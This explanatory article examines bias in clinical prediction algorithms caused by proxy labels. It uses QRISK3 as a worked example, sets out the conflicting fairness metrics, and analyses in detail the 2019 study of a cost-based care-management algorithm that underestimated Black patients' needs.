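# Gender bias in medical AI and the problem of proxy labels

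## How clinical algorithms score patients and what they learn from

Clinical algorithms are computer programs that use information about a patient to produce an estimate or a recommendation, such as the chance of a heart attack or the urgency of a visit. Gender bias in such a program is a systematic difference between women and men in how well its output matches what the patients need. Developers often cannot measure illness directly, so they train the program to predict something that hospitals and insurers record, such as a diagnosis, an admission or a bill. The problem with these substitutes, called proxy labels, is that women and men with the same illness may be recorded differently, so a program can predict the records accurately and still estimate the illness wrongly. This problem can arise in simple risk scores, in diagnostic models that read scans or blood tests, and in language models,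 the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

### One patient, one score

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from her own data. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that she has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that she will develop it (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*).

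QRISK3 is a prognostic model for heart disease and stroke, built from the records of English general practices. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes several example patients using the model's inputs. One is a white woman of 55 who smokes 10 to 19 cigarettes a day and has a close relative who had coronary heart disease before the age of 60. Her systolic blood pressure is 130, though her past readings have varied a good deal, and her weight and cholesterol are unremarkable. She has no diabetes and none of the other conditions on the model's list.

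To find out how much each input should count, the team took 7.9 million patients aged 25 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start, and followed their records until a first diagnosis appeared or the follow-up ended. They then fitted the model, which means choosing the weights that best reproduce what happened to those past patients. Women and men got separate equations. In the women's equation moderate smoking multiplies the rate of new disease by 1.95 and a family history by 1.58, both at the average age. In outline the equation is:

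10-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is an input, each b its weight, and S₀ the share of reference patients, with average measurements and none of the listed conditions, who stay free of disease for ten years. For the 55-year-old the answer is 11%. (A version that ignores the variability of her blood pressure gives 10%.)

A threshold turns that number into a decision. In England, the guidance body NICE sets the threshold at 10%. Under its *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025), adults at or above that risk should receive tailored advice on diet and lifestyle within three months of their assessment. The data do not determine the 10% threshold. The newest American guideline uses a different model, PREVENT, and sorts patients with cut-offs at 3%, 5% and 10%, according to White's *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026). UTICalc,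 the calculator that Anderson and colleagues study, estimates the chance of a urinary infection in a feverish child under two and recommends taking a urine sample by catheter if that chance is 2% or higher. Its designers wanted to miss very few infections, so they accepted many unnecessary catheters.

### Target, label and feature

The target, the label and the features are easy to confuse. The target is what the decision should depend on, which for the 55-year-old is whether she will develop heart disease or have a stroke. The label is the recorded quantity that developers fit the model to. In QRISK3, it is a code for coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") in a patient's general practice, hospital or death record. A feature is an input to the model, such as blood pressure.

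Even in a careful study, the label can differ from the target. Angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, made up 42% of the events in the QRISK3 data, and about a quarter of all events appeared only in the general practice record. Many of these labels therefore depended on a doctor recognising a condition and coding it. A woman whose doctor attributed her angina to anxiety would have been labelled healthy in the data used to fit the model.

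A proxy label stands in for a target nobody measured. Many hospitals use models that predict readmission within 30 days to decide who gets extra support after discharge. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four widely used readmission models and objected to each model's label. Readmission measures the use of care, which depends not only on how ill a patient is but also on her insurance, access to care, local hospitals and willingness to return. The best-known example of a proxy label comes from an American algorithm that predicted cost in place of illness. A recorded diagnosis is also a proxy for illness, but a much closer one than cost.

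A proxy feature, unlike a proxy label, is an input that carries information about a patient's group without naming it. Erectile dysfunction is an obvious example in QRISK3, since the records contain it only for men. A subtler one is whether a patient has a blood pressure reading, since practices had one for 83% of women and 68% of men. Neither does harm in QRISK3, which uses sex explicitly. But a developer who deleted the sex field from such data to make a model blind to sex would leave much of the information behind. Even removing every proxy feature would not fix a bad label, because the model would still be predicting the wrong quantity.

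Some features reflect how often patients see doctors more than whether they have a disease. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all statistically significant predictors, though none has much to do with stroke. Patients who see doctors often have more conditions and procedures in their records, quite possibly including strokes.

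### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a model gives each patient a score S and flags those who score at or above a threshold t. Let Y be 1 if the recorded outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and let G be the patient's group, w for women and m for men. "The model treats the groups alike" then has at least three reasonable meanings.

Calibration means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

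P(Y=1 | S=s, G=w) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=m), for every score s

Equal error rates means that the model wrongly flags the same share of healthy women as of healthy men, and misses the same share of ill women as of ill men:

P(S≥t | Y=0, G=w) = P(S≥t | Y=0, G=m)

P(S<t | Y=1, G=w) = P(S<t | Y=1, G=m)

Equal selection rates means that the model flags the same share of each group, ill or not:

P(S≥t | G=w) = P(S≥t | G=m)

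These conditions generally cannot all hold when the outcome is commoner in one group. The point became widely known through a quarrel over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The manufacturer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to one identity:

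FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. The base rate (p) is the share of the whole group that has it. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

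In the patients on whom Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3, the observed ten-year risk was 5.8% in women and 7.5% in men. If a hypothetical score missed a quarter of future cases in each sex, and one in five of its flags were correct in each sex, the identity means it would have to flag 18.5% of the women who stay healthy and 24.3% of the men who do. It would also flag about 22% of all women and 28% of all men. These gaps follow from the difference in base rates, even though nobody in the example has been mistreated.

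Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They use calibration in a strict sense, where a score of 11% comes true for 11% of the patients who get it, in each group separately. The scores in a group then add up to its number of cases. Write x for the average score of the people without the outcome and y for the average score of those with it, and this becomes:

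(1−p)x + py = p

If x and y are the same for women and men while p is not, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Even meeting all the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Equal selection also conflicts with these conditions when base rates differ. Calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group, so the group averages must differ too. A test with equal error rates can flag the same share of women and men only if it flags the ill and the healthy equally often, which makes it useless.

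Someone therefore has to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and the choice depends on how the score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict by simulating 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. No single threshold closes the gap in error rates. A separate threshold for each group can, but then two patients with the same risk may get different care. The book argues that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, while a score that a physician reads against a single threshold is unusable without calibration. The argument for calibration seems right for QRISK3.

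None of the three conditions measures what happens to patients afterwards. When UTICalc's developers removed race from its inputs in 2022, the shares of true infections it caught in Black children and in other children became more equal. Anderson and colleagues then ran the old and new versions through a decision tree that assigned cost-based values to catheters, antibiotics and missed infections. The estimated gap between the groups' expected outcomes roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, so there may be a real benefit that was too small for their data to confirm.

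A deeper limit is that Y is the label in every formula above, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to recorded heart disease and badly calibrated to actual heart disease. *Predictably unequal* notes that this kind of error is hard to diagnose from the data because the outcome means something different in each group; finding it takes outside knowledge of how the records came about. The base rates have the same weakness. *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool* counted 7.5 new cases of cardiovascular disease per 1,000 person-years in men and 5.5 in women. Much of that difference is surely real, but the count alone doesn't show how much of it is due to missed diagnoses in women.

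### Why records can mislead about women

A medical record is produced in the course of care and contains what a patient reported, what a clinician took seriously enough to test, and what somebody then coded. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgment and available resources rather than standard criteria, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* counts systematic over- and underdiagnosis of a group as a form of label bias. This is a particular concern for women because older research found that physicians often attributed women's symptoms to excessive anxiety and made more diagnostic errors with female patients, even when test results were positive.

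The broadest recent survey of this research is *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), a scoping review published in PLOS ONE in September 2026. Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched for studies from 2018 to 2023 that measured the care real patients received. They found 41 papers, 26 of them American and 15 on cardiovascular medicine. Of the 38 retrospective case series, which look back through existing records, 33 reported a statistically significant difference in treatment between male and female patients. So did 25 of the 29 that used multivariate analysis, which adjusts for other differences between the patients.

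The adjusted results below, all from the review, show the range. A figure under 1 means women had lower odds of receiving the treatment than men.

| Care | Odds for women relative to men |
|---|---|
| Procedure to reopen a narrowed heart artery (two studies) | 0.60 and 0.69 |
| Clozapine for treatment-resistant schizophrenia | 0.66 |
| Statin prescription (two studies) | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Liver transplant (one of two studies) | 0.78 |
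| Nineteen measures of diabetes care | 0.87 to 1.06, none significant |
| Drugs for dementia | 1.71 |

The tally of 33 out of 38 needs careful reading because it counts differences in either direction and weights tiny and large ones equally. In a database of millions, even tiny differences reach statistical significance. Researchers may also be more likely to report a difference than the lack of one. The pattern in heart care is harder to dismiss because several studies with adjusted figures found large gaps in the same direction.

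Women and men may differ in disease severity, other illnesses, and preferences, so a difference in treatment does not by itself prove unfairness. In one study of Parkinson's disease, women had about half the odds of referral for deep brain stimulation, a surgical implant that eases symptoms. Once referred, women had the surgery about as often as men. Among patients who did not have it, women were more likely than men to have declined by choice. Women's lower referral rate might reflect doctors' assumptions, or earlier conversations in which women said no. Veenhuizen and O’Malley conclude that their evidence cannot separate inequity from other causes.

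Even a justified difference in testing between women and men affects the data used to train a model. One study in the review found that women's odds of having coronary angiography, an X-ray examination that shows narrowed heart arteries, were 0.66 times men's. If a patient doesn't have an angiogram, for whatever reason, it can't add a diagnosis to their record. Women's records don't always contain less data than men's, as the blood pressure readings in QRISK3 show, so developers have to work out the direction of the error separately for each label.

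### Sex and gender

Sex refers to biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and in practice often to the category assigned at birth or listed on legal documents. Gender is social and includes a person's identity and expression, as well as the norms and institutions that treat women and men differently. Either could produce a gap in care. Hormones may change how a disease presents, and a clinician may respond differently to the same complaint because the patient is a woman.

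Studies blur sex and gender partly because they coincide for most people, and partly because the available data often don't record them separately. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, where every record had a legal sex but only 20% had a gender identity or a sex assigned at birth. The confusion carries over into clinical tools. In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 821 tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, and found 84 that ask for sex or gender. Sixteen of these mixed up the terms, nearly always by asking for "gender" and offering "male" and "female" as answers. Most of the studies behind the tools had copied the sex or gender field from health records.

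The same holds for the scoping review, despite the word "genders" in its title. Veenhuizen and O'Malley treat all their results as differences by administrative sex, the category recorded in the patient's file, because none of the 41 papers reported anything on gender.

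## The 2019 study of an algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The clearest demonstration that a proxy label can bias a clinical score comes from American programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These "high-risk care management" programmes give patients dedicated nurses to coordinate their care and extra appointments with their primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The label caused this bias, because the algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and American health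 care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

Researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, so they usually have to guess why it makes errors. This team had the inputs, the scores, the label and data on the patients' later health. They took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis.

### The patients and the score

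The data covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were under risk-based contracts, which make the hospital bear part of the financial risk of a patient's care. Of these patients, 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as white. Their average age was 51. Commercial plans insured 71% of them, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, insured the rest.

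Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including her age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information from her records to her doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling her.

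The target was a patient's need for care, and the label was her total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was a plausible label because the programme existed partly to cut costs, sicker patients generally cost more, and insurance claims record spending well. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated ten widely used ones of this kind in 2016.

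The study measured bias by race, not by sex or gender. Women made up 63% of the sample and sex was one of the algorithm's inputs, but the paper reports no comparison of women and men with the same score. Whether a cost label also disadvantages women depends on how their health spending relates to their illness, which these results don't show.

### Sicker at the same score

A hospital that ranks patients by need wants those with the same score to be equally ill, whatever their race. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tested calibration against health instead of against the label:

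E[H | S=s, Black] = E[H | S=s, white], for every score s

E means the average, S is the score, and H is the patient's health in the year that the score was meant to predict. The main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or kidney failure. The two sides of the equation differed. At the 97th percentile of the score, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

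A count of conditions ignores how severe each one is, so the team also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Extrapolating from patients in earlier trials and long-term studies, the team estimated that gaps of this size imply differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

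The programme could have distorted this comparison. If it had quickly improved the health of high-scoring patients, their later test results would have understated how ill they were when the algorithm scored them. The team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

### Equal costs at the same score

The algorithm did well at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same medical costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

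The scores could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, nearly a quarter of the average patient's cost in the sample. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, a difference of 12%. But they also had 58% more chronic conditions, 1.90 on average against 1.20, so the difference in spending was much smaller than the difference in illness. The algorithm's average score for them was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th.

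Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This is roughly what one would expect if their illnesses more often went untreated until they became serious, though the spending figures alone can't prove it.

Obermeyer and colleagues offer two broad explanations for the gap, drawn from earlier research. One is poverty, which makes care harder to use even for people with insurance, who may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. The other is the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including discrimination, doctors' assumptions about Black patients' intelligence or pain tolerance, and patients' distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white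 doctor. The study's data are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes to the gap. The algorithm would make the same error whatever the mix, since each cause lowers spending without lowering need.

### Swapping patients at the cut-off

To show how the gap affected places on the programme, the team simulated a version of the score with no difference in health between Black and white patients at the cut-off. Suppose a white patient just above the 97th percentile has two chronic conditions and a Black patient just below it has five. In the simulation, the Black patient takes the white patient's place. The swaps continue until the white patient next in line to lose a place is as ill as the Black patient next in line to gain one. They raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share also rose at every other cut-off above the median.

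The 46.5% figure is better understood as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast of who would get help under a better algorithm. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of extra help that Black patients would receive if the disparity were gone. That is too strong, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. The simulation also only replaces white patients with Black patients, so a very ill white patient who fell below the cut-off stays there.

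### Three labels for the same patients

A second experiment comes closer to such a forecast. The team trained three new models on two thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The models used the same training method and the same kind of inputs, without race, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year.

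The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest. It shows what share of each outcome later recorded in the test sample they accounted for, and what proportion of them were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
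| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly by the usual measures of prediction. Each predicts its own label best and the others reasonably well. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. Obermeyer and colleagues call the problem label choice bias, meaning that a model's errors about the target differ between groups because its developers trained it on a proxy label.

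When the algorithm predicts chronic conditions instead of total cost, the patients it selects account for 12.1% of later spending instead of 16.5%, which matters to a hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients. But their share of avoidable costs, which a care programme has the best chance of reducing, hardly changes, from 18.7% to 18.2%. On these numbers, a hospital could have chosen a much fairer label and still selected patients with nearly the same share of avoidable costs.

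The model in the middle row also predicted a cost, but only avoidable cost. It closed more than half the gap between the other two models, probably because emergency care is one of the areas where Black patients' spending was relatively high. The problem was therefore less that the label was money than that total cost included a lot of care that Black patients had less access to.

### What the doctors changed

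Enrolment in the programme depended on more than the algorithm's score. Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and practical matters such as the location of a patient's practice also had an effect. Counting each patient once per year, 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled and 11.9% of the whole sample.

The team simulated other ways of filling the same number of places to estimate how much of this was due to the doctors. If doctors had added nothing about race or illness beyond the score, the group would have been 18.3% Black. The team calculated this by picking patients at random within each percentile of the score, at that percentile's actual enrolment rate. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile raised the share to 26.9%, and choosing by predicted health alone raised it to 29.2%.

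Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the effect. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is under one percentage point and, by the paper's own test, well within the range of chance (P = 0.83). Doctors had the patients' records and could in principle have done much better, but the study does not show why they didn't.

### The manufacturer's replication and its public reply

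The paper does not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured people and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

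The researchers and the company then tried to fix the algorithm by replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the inputs and the training process the same. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change required no new statistical method, and the model still did not use race.

This is the best evidence that the finding extends beyond one hospital, but the paper does not report how many Black patients the national data contained, so readers cannot convert the totals into a gap per patient. And if the health part of the new index counted the same chronic conditions that the team used to measure the bias, that overlap guaranteed some of the improvement. A harder test would have compared blood pressure or blood sugar before and after the repair.

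Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes a public statement in which Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusions "misleading". The company argued that the cost model was only one of many things that should guide enrolment, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database includes both this objection and the fact that Optum had repeated the analysis and found the same results.

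UnitedHealth also said that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study confirms this, but predicting cost accurately doesn't answer the criticism that hospitals were using predicted cost to find patients with complex health needs. The appeal to doctors' judgment is more relevant, but the enrolment figures are evidence against it, at least at this hospital.

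In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue that carried the study, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. It is unclear what came of their demand, or whether Optum ever sold a version with the corrected label, although Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, towards that goal.

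### A rival product without the gap

Other companies sell scores that predict cost, and at least one of them passed a similar test. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. They scored everyone with two models that use a year of claims to predict the next year's costs, then counted chronic conditions. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had 21.5 conditions on average and white patients 21.7. With the other model, both groups had 22.1. (These counts are far higher than those in the 2019 study because the patients were older and the definition of a chronic condition was different.)

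Rode and Leida work for Milliman, which makes the models, so they had an interest in the result. They suggest that the models avoided bias because, unlike the one in the 2019 study, they do not use a patient's past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. Their averages suggest another explanation. In 2017 the Black patients in the matched sample cost an average of $978 a month and had 9.4 recorded conditions, while the white patients cost $915 and had 9.3. Black patients did not cost less for the same amount of recorded illness, so a cost label was unlikely to understate their needs. If that is right, the size and even the direction of a cost label's bias depend on how spending relates to illness in the population that the algorithm scores.

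Rode and Leida had no test results, only diagnoses from insurance claims, and the models calculated the scores mainly from those same diagnoses. They acknowledge that their analysis would miss illnesses that no doctor recorded. If such illnesses were more common among Black patients, the two groups could look equally ill in the claims data when Black patients were in fact sicker.

Later researchers have mostly used the 2019 data for other purposes. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used them to study when extra inputs make a model worse at predicting the real target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used them to test a method for spotting a flawed label in a sample of 1,024 patients. Neither is an independent replication, because both use the data in which Obermeyer and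 colleagues found the bias.

### Recorded illness as the yardstick

The 2019 study shares a weakness with Rode and Leida's, though in a milder form, because its main measure of health is a count of recorded diagnoses.

This weakness probably made the study's estimate too small. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors had fewer routine chances to diagnose them. If their records were missing more conditions, the real gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. Black patients' more frequent emergency visits could instead have led to extra diagnoses and made the estimate too large, but the test results make this unlikely to explain the whole gap. A blood sugar reading does not depend on which diagnoses a doctor recorded, but someone still has to order the test, so missed care can affect these measurements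 too.

The size of the spending gap may depend on the choice of hospital, since every patient in the study had insurance and a primary care doctor. The gap might be larger among people with neither, or smaller in places where access to care is more equal. The manufacturer's national data reduce this uncertainty for people with commercial insurance, but not for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

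### Whether care management helps

Inferring harm from a biased score requires assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. Hospitals make this assumption when they rank patients by need. Ideally, they would give places to the patients whose health the programme would improve most, but that is hard to estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and work within it. They also describe the programmes as widely considered effective, but randomised trials, most of them published later, have had more mixed results.

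The best-known trial took place in Camden, New Jersey. Researchers randomly assigned 800 patients with repeated hospital admissions to either usual care or a programme in which nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home after discharge. About 62% of each group were back in hospital within 180 days. Admissions among the visited patients fell sharply compared with the six months before, but they fell just as much in the usual-care group. People who enter a programme at their sickest tend to improve anyway, which is a good reason to distrust favourable studies that have no control group.

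Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more in the programme. But people who keep appointments may differ in other ways from people who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

A much larger trial in Contra Costa County, California, had better results. In *Effect of social needs case management on hospital use*, Brown, Hernandez and colleagues studied a year-long programme that helped adults on Medicaid with social as well as medical problems. The trial covered 57,972 enrolments of people in the top 15% of risk (Physician's Weekly, 2022). Hospital admissions were 11% lower in the group offered help, and avoidable admissions were 28% lower (Medical Xpress, 2022). However, the savings came to only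 17% of the programme's annual cost, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Health system's social needs program reduced utilization*.

Two small trials of more intensive programmes found larger savings, and each had an author from the 2019 study. *Impact of Complex Care Management on Spending and Utilization* (Powers, Modarai and colleagues, 2020) analysed 198 Medicaid patients in Memphis and found that those offered the programme cost $7,732 less a year than those who were not, with a plausible range of about $550 to $14,900. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (Rowe, Gulla and colleagues, 2022) analysed 131 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that monthly spending rose by $1,933 less for patients in the programme than for those outside it. Falls in admissions and emergency visits were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

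These results suggest that care management can help some patients and that choosing them well matters. The Boston team chose patients in several steps rather than relying on a score. They narrowed a list of 772 high-risk patients by cost and emergency visits, had doctors read the records for signs that a patient was likely to benefit, and then asked each patient's own doctor, which left 166 patients. By contrast, *Association Between Care Management and Outcomes Among Patients With Complex Needs* compared American health care organisations that reported doing more care management with those that reported doing less, and found no significant difference in avoidable admissions among their patients with complex needs. That study was observational, and organisations with more difficult patients may have invested more in managing them.

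None of the trials tested the programme in the 2019 study, whose patients mostly had commercial insurance. If that programme did little good, the Black patients whom the algorithm passed over lost less than the headlines implied. The finding about the score would hold either way, because it concerns only how ill patients were at the same score. Hospitals also use risk scores for other purposes, where the same error could matter more.

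Perhaps the more serious challenge is that need and benefit may differ. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, tried to predict benefit directly, using records from 23,455 Medicaid patients in North Carolina who had received care management and 14,839 from an earlier period who had not. They estimated what each patient would have cost without the programme, compared this with the actual cost, and trained a model on the difference. The patients with the largest predicted savings were often not the sickest or the most expensive. Even among people with heart failure, chronic lung disease and another serious condition, only 15% reached the threshold at which the programme now gives patients priority. Savings were better predicted by signs that a patient was not taking her medicines regularly, or was using more care than her illnesses would explain,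 than by any diagnosis. Choosing patients this way appeared to bring two to three times the return of the usual methods, although the comparison was not randomised.

On this evidence, a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, and an algorithm that predicts it perfectly could still send help to the wrong people. But DuBard and Jackson's alternative is to measure benefit in dollars saved, which brings back the problem Obermeyer and colleagues identified. A woman whose diabetes had gone untreated for years might gain more from a care manager than anyone else on the list. Her spending would probably rise once she started treatment, and a model trained on savings would rank patients like her at the bottom.

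## How a flawed label produces a biased score

A little algebra explains the bias in the 2019 study and why the usual ways of improving a model don't remove it. The algebra applies to any label that captures a smaller share of illness in one group than in another, so it covers missed diagnoses, doctors' ratings and faulty tests as well as cost.

### The algebra of a cost label

Let H be a patient's need for care and C her cost, and suppose that

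C = a × H + noise

The factor a is what the health system spends per unit of need. It is the same for everyone within a group but differs between groups. The noise is everything else that moves a bill up or down, and in each group it averages zero among patients with the same score. Developers then train a score R to predict cost, and it is calibrated in both groups, so patients with score R cost R on average:

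R = E[C | R] = a × E[H | R]

Dividing by a gives the average need at each score:

E[H | R] = R / a

In an illustrative example, a is 1 for a well-served group and 0.8 for an underserved group, and costs are in thousands of dollars. Patients with a score of 4 cost $4,000 on average in both groups. Their average need is 4/1 = 4 in the well-served group and 4/0.8 = 5 in the underserved group. The underserved patients are therefore 25% sicker at the same score, and this difference is 25% at every other score too.

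That figure happens to be close to the 26% gap at the 97th percentile in the 2019 study, but real cost gaps need not be proportional. If underserved patients instead cost a fixed $1,000 less at every level of need, they would have one extra unit of need at every score. That extra unit is a 25% difference at a score of 4 and a 5% difference at a score of 20.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that mismeasured proxies are a distinct source of algorithmic bias and are harder to detect than other sources. The algebra suggests that this is because checking the score against the label compares it with a quantity that contains the same error.

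### Why better modelling does not help

Scores estimated from a few hundred patients' records would be unstable, but with millions of records they would converge on the true average cost, which is a × need. The factor a reflects how the health system spends money, so more data from the same system would not remove it.

Higher accuracy doesn't help either. If there were no noise and the model predicted every bill to the dollar, R would equal a × H for each patient. Every underserved patient with a score of 4 would then have a need of exactly 5, rather than 5 on average.

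Deleting the group variable can remove the bias, but only under a condition that medical data rarely meet. Suppose the features carry information only about a patient's need, and the two groups are the same size at every level of need. The model then can't separate the groups and predicts the average cost, 0.9 × H, for everyone. Patients with equal needs get equal scores, although the predicted cost is too high for one group and too low for the other. But if the features include past spending, or anything else that differs between equally ill members of the two groups, the model can separate the groups again, as the algorithm in the 2019 study largely did without using race.

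Keeping the group variable would at least let developers correct each score by dividing it by *a*, the ratio of cost to need. However, they cannot calculate *a* from cost records alone.

Random error in a label is much less harmful than error that varies systematically with who the patient is. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the target only by independent noise, extra information generally improves predictions of the target too. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already warned that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that models can magnify the errors in them.

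### Care used instead of care needed

Cost and hospital readmission both measure how much care a patient used. For these labels, a is the amount of care a group receives per unit of need, and it can be low for one type of care and high for another. In the 2019 study, total spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. But Wang and colleagues note that American readmission rates are higher than average among Black, Hispanic and poorer patients. Those extra readmissions could reflect worse illness, poor follow-up after discharge, or both. A hospital therefore can't assume that every measure of care use will understate a disadvantaged group's needs.

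### Diagnoses missing because nobody ran the test

Many models take their labels from test results, and developers commonly count untested patients as healthy. Developers of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often do this because the definition of sepsis relies on laboratory tests. They could instead train only on tested patients, but the resulting model may not apply to anyone else. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens when doctors test some groups less than others.

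If the test is perfectly accurate, then in each group

P(recorded as ill) = P(tested | ill) × P(ill)

If a label counts only the ill patients who were tested, a score calibrated to that label estimates the true risk multiplied by the share of ill patients who get a test. Suppose doctors test 90% of ill patients in one group and 60% in another. A score of 9% then means a true risk of 10% in the first group and 15% in the second.

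The paper distinguishes disparate censorship, a difference in overall testing rates between groups, from undertesting, in which patients at the same risk have different chances of being tested. A difference in overall rates may be harmless if one group is healthier, while equal rates can hide undertesting if one group is sicker and should be tested more. Undertesting creates false labels only if some of the untested patients are ill. A feedback loop can then follow, in which the model underestimates the undertested group's risk, doctors who rely on it order fewer tests, and the next round of training data contains even fewer of the group's diagnoses.

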